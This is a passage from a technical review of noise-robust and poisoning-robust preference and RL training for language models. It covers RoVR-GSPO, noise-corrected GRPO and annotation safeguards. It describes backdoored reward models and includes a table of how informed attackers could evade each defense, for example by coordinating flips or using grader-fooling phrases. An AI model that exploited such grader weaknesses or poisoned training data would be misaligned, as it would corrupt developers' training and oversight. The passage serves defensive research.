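Subtracting the median makes the best clean response's advantage positive again but leaves it tiny, because the outlier still inflates the scale. Removing the division keeps the full gap between the clean responses but lets the outlier dominate the update. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this trade-off if it subtracts a stable centre and divides the raw distances by one shared scale. As the outlier grows, either its own advantage grows without bound or the clean advantages shrink to zero. Avoiding both requires limiting the distances themselves.

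### Bounding an extreme reward

RoVR-GSPO, the method that Li, Tian and colleagues built on this result, has a robust centre $\theta$ and a bounded distance from it. For a response with reward $r_i$, the bounded distance is

$$\chi_i = \frac{r_i-\theta}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\dfrac{r_i-\theta}{\kappa}\right)^2}}.$$

A distance much smaller than $\kappa$ hardly changes, and no distance can exceed $\kappa$. The method then divides by the root mean square of the bounded distances. The last row of the table above applies this step with the median as the centre and $\kappa = 3$. A smaller $\kappa$ protects more strongly against errors but also compresses the lead of a response that really is exceptional.

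To find the centre, the method divides the group into blocks, calculates a robust centre for each block, and combines the results, starting from their median. The guarantee covers $q$ completely corrupted blocks together with $s$ corrupted rewards in each remaining block, provided there are at least $2q+1$ blocks and each has at least $2s+1$ responses. Setting both $q$ and $s$ to one therefore requires three blocks of three, or nine responses, so a group of eight can be protected against either kind of corruption but not both.

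The placement of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose the method split nine responses into three blocks of three, took the plain median reward in each block, and then took the median of those three results. It could withstand five wrong rewards if three filled one block and the other two fell in separate blocks, but four could defeat it if two fell in each of two blocks. A single median of all nine rewards would withstand any four. The developer therefore has to assign responses to blocks in a way that an attacker can't predict or influence.

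In the earlier tests on saved rewards, an error of sixteen overall standard deviations moved the ordinary mean by one standard deviation and the robust centre by 0.06. With the bounded distances added, the clean responses kept 52% of their original differences, compared with less than 4% without them. When the error was four standard deviations, they kept 53% with the bounded distances.

In actual training, RoVR-GSPO scored higher than GSPO, a GRPO variant that weights each response as a whole, in all 20 mathematics comparisons, with scores averaged over three runs. RoVR-GSPO changes both the reward and how GSPO combines the probabilities of a response's tokens. In an ablation with Qwen3-4B-Base and a reward model, the reward change alone added 1.0 point on average, the token change alone 2.2, and the two together 4.0. These runs had no deliberately corrupted rewards.

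The reward change does little for simple correctness checks. With one block and the same scale for the centre and the bound, the bounded distances add up to zero. If rewards are only 0 or 1, dividing those distances by their root mean square then gives exactly the ordinary GRPO advantages. A false positive in a group of eight wrong answers therefore still gets an advantage of +2.65.

### Correcting for a known error rate

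El Mansouri and colleagues address 0/1 errors by estimating how often the grader makes them. With $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ again the false positive and false negative rates, their method replaces the observed reward $\tilde{r}$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

If 10% of wrong responses are accepted and 20% of right ones are rejected, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right responses then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0.

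This formula alone has no effect on GRPO. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which removes the formula's shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes its change in scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate the standard deviation the rewards would have had without errors, by subtracting the variance that the flips add.

For Dr. GRPO, which has no such division, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$. The experiments use the same error rates for all prompts, so this factor is constant and increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A natural control would be an uncorrected run with that penalty reduced by the same factor.

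Like rDPO, the method corrects the average but makes an individual error larger. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong but one is judged correct, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. The correction raises the misjudged response's advantage from 0.875 to 1.25 in Dr. GRPO, and from 2.65 to about 4.85 in GRPO, where the estimated true spread in the group is small. With the rates reversed, the variance estimate for this group is negative, and the method replaces it with a small positive number, which then determines the size of the advantage.

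The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when two real reward models supplied the training rewards.

| Training setup | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO, Llama-based reward model | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO, AceMath reward model | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO, Llama-based reward model | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO, AceMath reward model | 52.5% | 59.2% |
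| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO, Llama-based reward model | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO, AceMath reward model | 72.4% | 75.2% |

The correction helped in every row, and also with artificial flips, but another result suggests that some gains are close to the variation between runs. For GRPO, the researchers tested the reward formula without the new standard deviation. This should produce the same updates as no correction, yet accuracy changed from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. A gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run is therefore weak evidence, though the gain of 6.7 points is harder to dismiss.

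The method's main drawback is that it needs calibration. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, and used their known answers to measure the reward model's errors. They made the wrong examples by changing numbers in correct solutions, and a reward model may be better or worse at detecting these than at detecting a language model's own mistakes. The error rates can also change during training if the language model starts using a phrase that the reward model scores highly.

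### Safeguards during data collection

Repeated judgments have the strongest theoretical support, but collecting three rankings for every prompt triples the annotation cost. A developer could instead repeat only the doubtful judgments. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, experimenters had flipped about 60% of the pairs that ROPO discarded. Sending the discarded pairs to two more annotators would recover many of the 40% that hadn't been flipped. If the filter flags a fifth of the data, this adds 40% to the number of judgments, compared with 200% for repeating every judgment twice.

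For rankings, one check is to ask a second annotator to compare only the first and last responses. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D. If the recorded ranking is D, A, B, C, the second annotator compares D with C and should prefer C. If the recorded ranking is B, C, D, A, they compare B with A and should prefer A. One extra comparison can therefore detect when the worst response was ranked first or the best was ranked last, but it would miss swaps in the middle of the list. This check and the targeted repeats are untested proposals.

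Limiting each annotator's share of the work reduces what one dishonest person can do. With 40 annotators doing equal amounts, each controls 2.5% of the labels, which is within the 0.5% to 5% range that published attacks have used. Bringing each person's share below 0.5% would require more than 200 annotators.

Combining a limit with majority votes is more effective. Suppose a developer randomly assigns three of 40 annotators to each prompt. One dishonest annotator can never form a majority alone. Two who work together would both be assigned to about 0.4% of prompts, and on the rest they could succeed only if an honest annotator made a mistake. But if the attackers can choose or write their prompts, they can concentrate on the ones that contain a trigger, so random assignment is as important as the limit. The published attack studies report how many pairs were poisoned, which suggests how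 strict a limit should be, but they don't test one.

Developers should also record which comparisons an annotator judged and which ones a program inferred. In the earlier example, one false link between two chains created 20 false comparisons. If an auditor later finds the wrong judgment, deleting it alone would leave the other 19. With a record of the source judgments, a program can also delete every comparison inferred from the wrong one. It can also keep all comparisons from one ranking on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the test comparisons don't simply follow from the training ones by transitivity.

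Keeping this record takes little more than storage. Developers can still train on the inferred pairs, which greatly improved reward models in Choi and colleagues' experiments even with noisy judgments. A developer could give inferred pairs less weight, but the best weight would depend on the annotators' error rate.

An influence audit estimates how much each label affects a result the developer cares about, then sends the most influential labels for review. For a reward model with fixed features, the earlier formula for the effect of one flipped label gives this estimate without retraining. In Huang and colleagues' leaderboard study, two of 57,477 votes determined the leader, so reviewers would have needed to check only those two. This evidence comes from fitted scores on a connected graph. In a language model, the features change during training, so the estimates would be rougher and take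 more computation.

Influence audits are better at finding isolated errors than coordinated ones. If 1,000 flipped labels each push the model slightly towards long answers, an audit may not distinguish any of them from unflipped labels. An audit based on ordinary prompts could also miss a backdoor, since Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones when the trigger was absent.

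### Attackers who know the defense

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and chooses the corruption to get around it. The published tests of these training methods instead use corruption that follows a rule fixed in advance. Wang calls one setting adversarial, but it consists of random flips.

| Defense | Corruption in the tests | How an informed attacker could respond |
|---|---|---|
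| Robust Plackett-Luce | Near-tie swaps, promotions to first place, reward model errors | Submit the most damaging ranking, since the loss does not discount it |
| rDPO | Random flips, fixed backdoors | Make all the errors agree |
| ROPO | Random flips | Flip pairs about which the model is unsure |
| FA-DPO | Flips that depend on features of the pair | Choose flips that these features do not predict |
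| Noise-corrected GRPO | Random flips, reward model errors | Use a phrase that fools the grader but is absent from the calibration set |
| RoVR-GSPO | One shifted reward per group, without retraining | Submit several moderately wrong rewards instead of one extreme one |

The theory behind RoVR-GSPO covers an attacker who sets the corrupted rewards after seeing the clean ones, as long as the number of corrupted blocks and responses stays within the limits. Under some assumptions about the clean rewards, it guarantees that the centre and advantages stay stable with high probability, but it doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave.

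A defense could still be useful if avoiding it weakens the attack. The most effective attack on DPO that Pathmanathan and colleagues found flips the pairs in which a clean model most strongly favours the correct response, which are also the pairs that ROPO discounts most. An attacker who flips near-ties instead would avoid the discount but might need more flips to do the same damage. An experiment could test this by using the same number of flips for both attacks, training with ROPO on each poisoned dataset, and comparing the results with and without a trigger. The trigger matters because a model that has already learned the poisoned preference assigns the false labels a high probability, so ROPO discounts them no more than other plausible labels.
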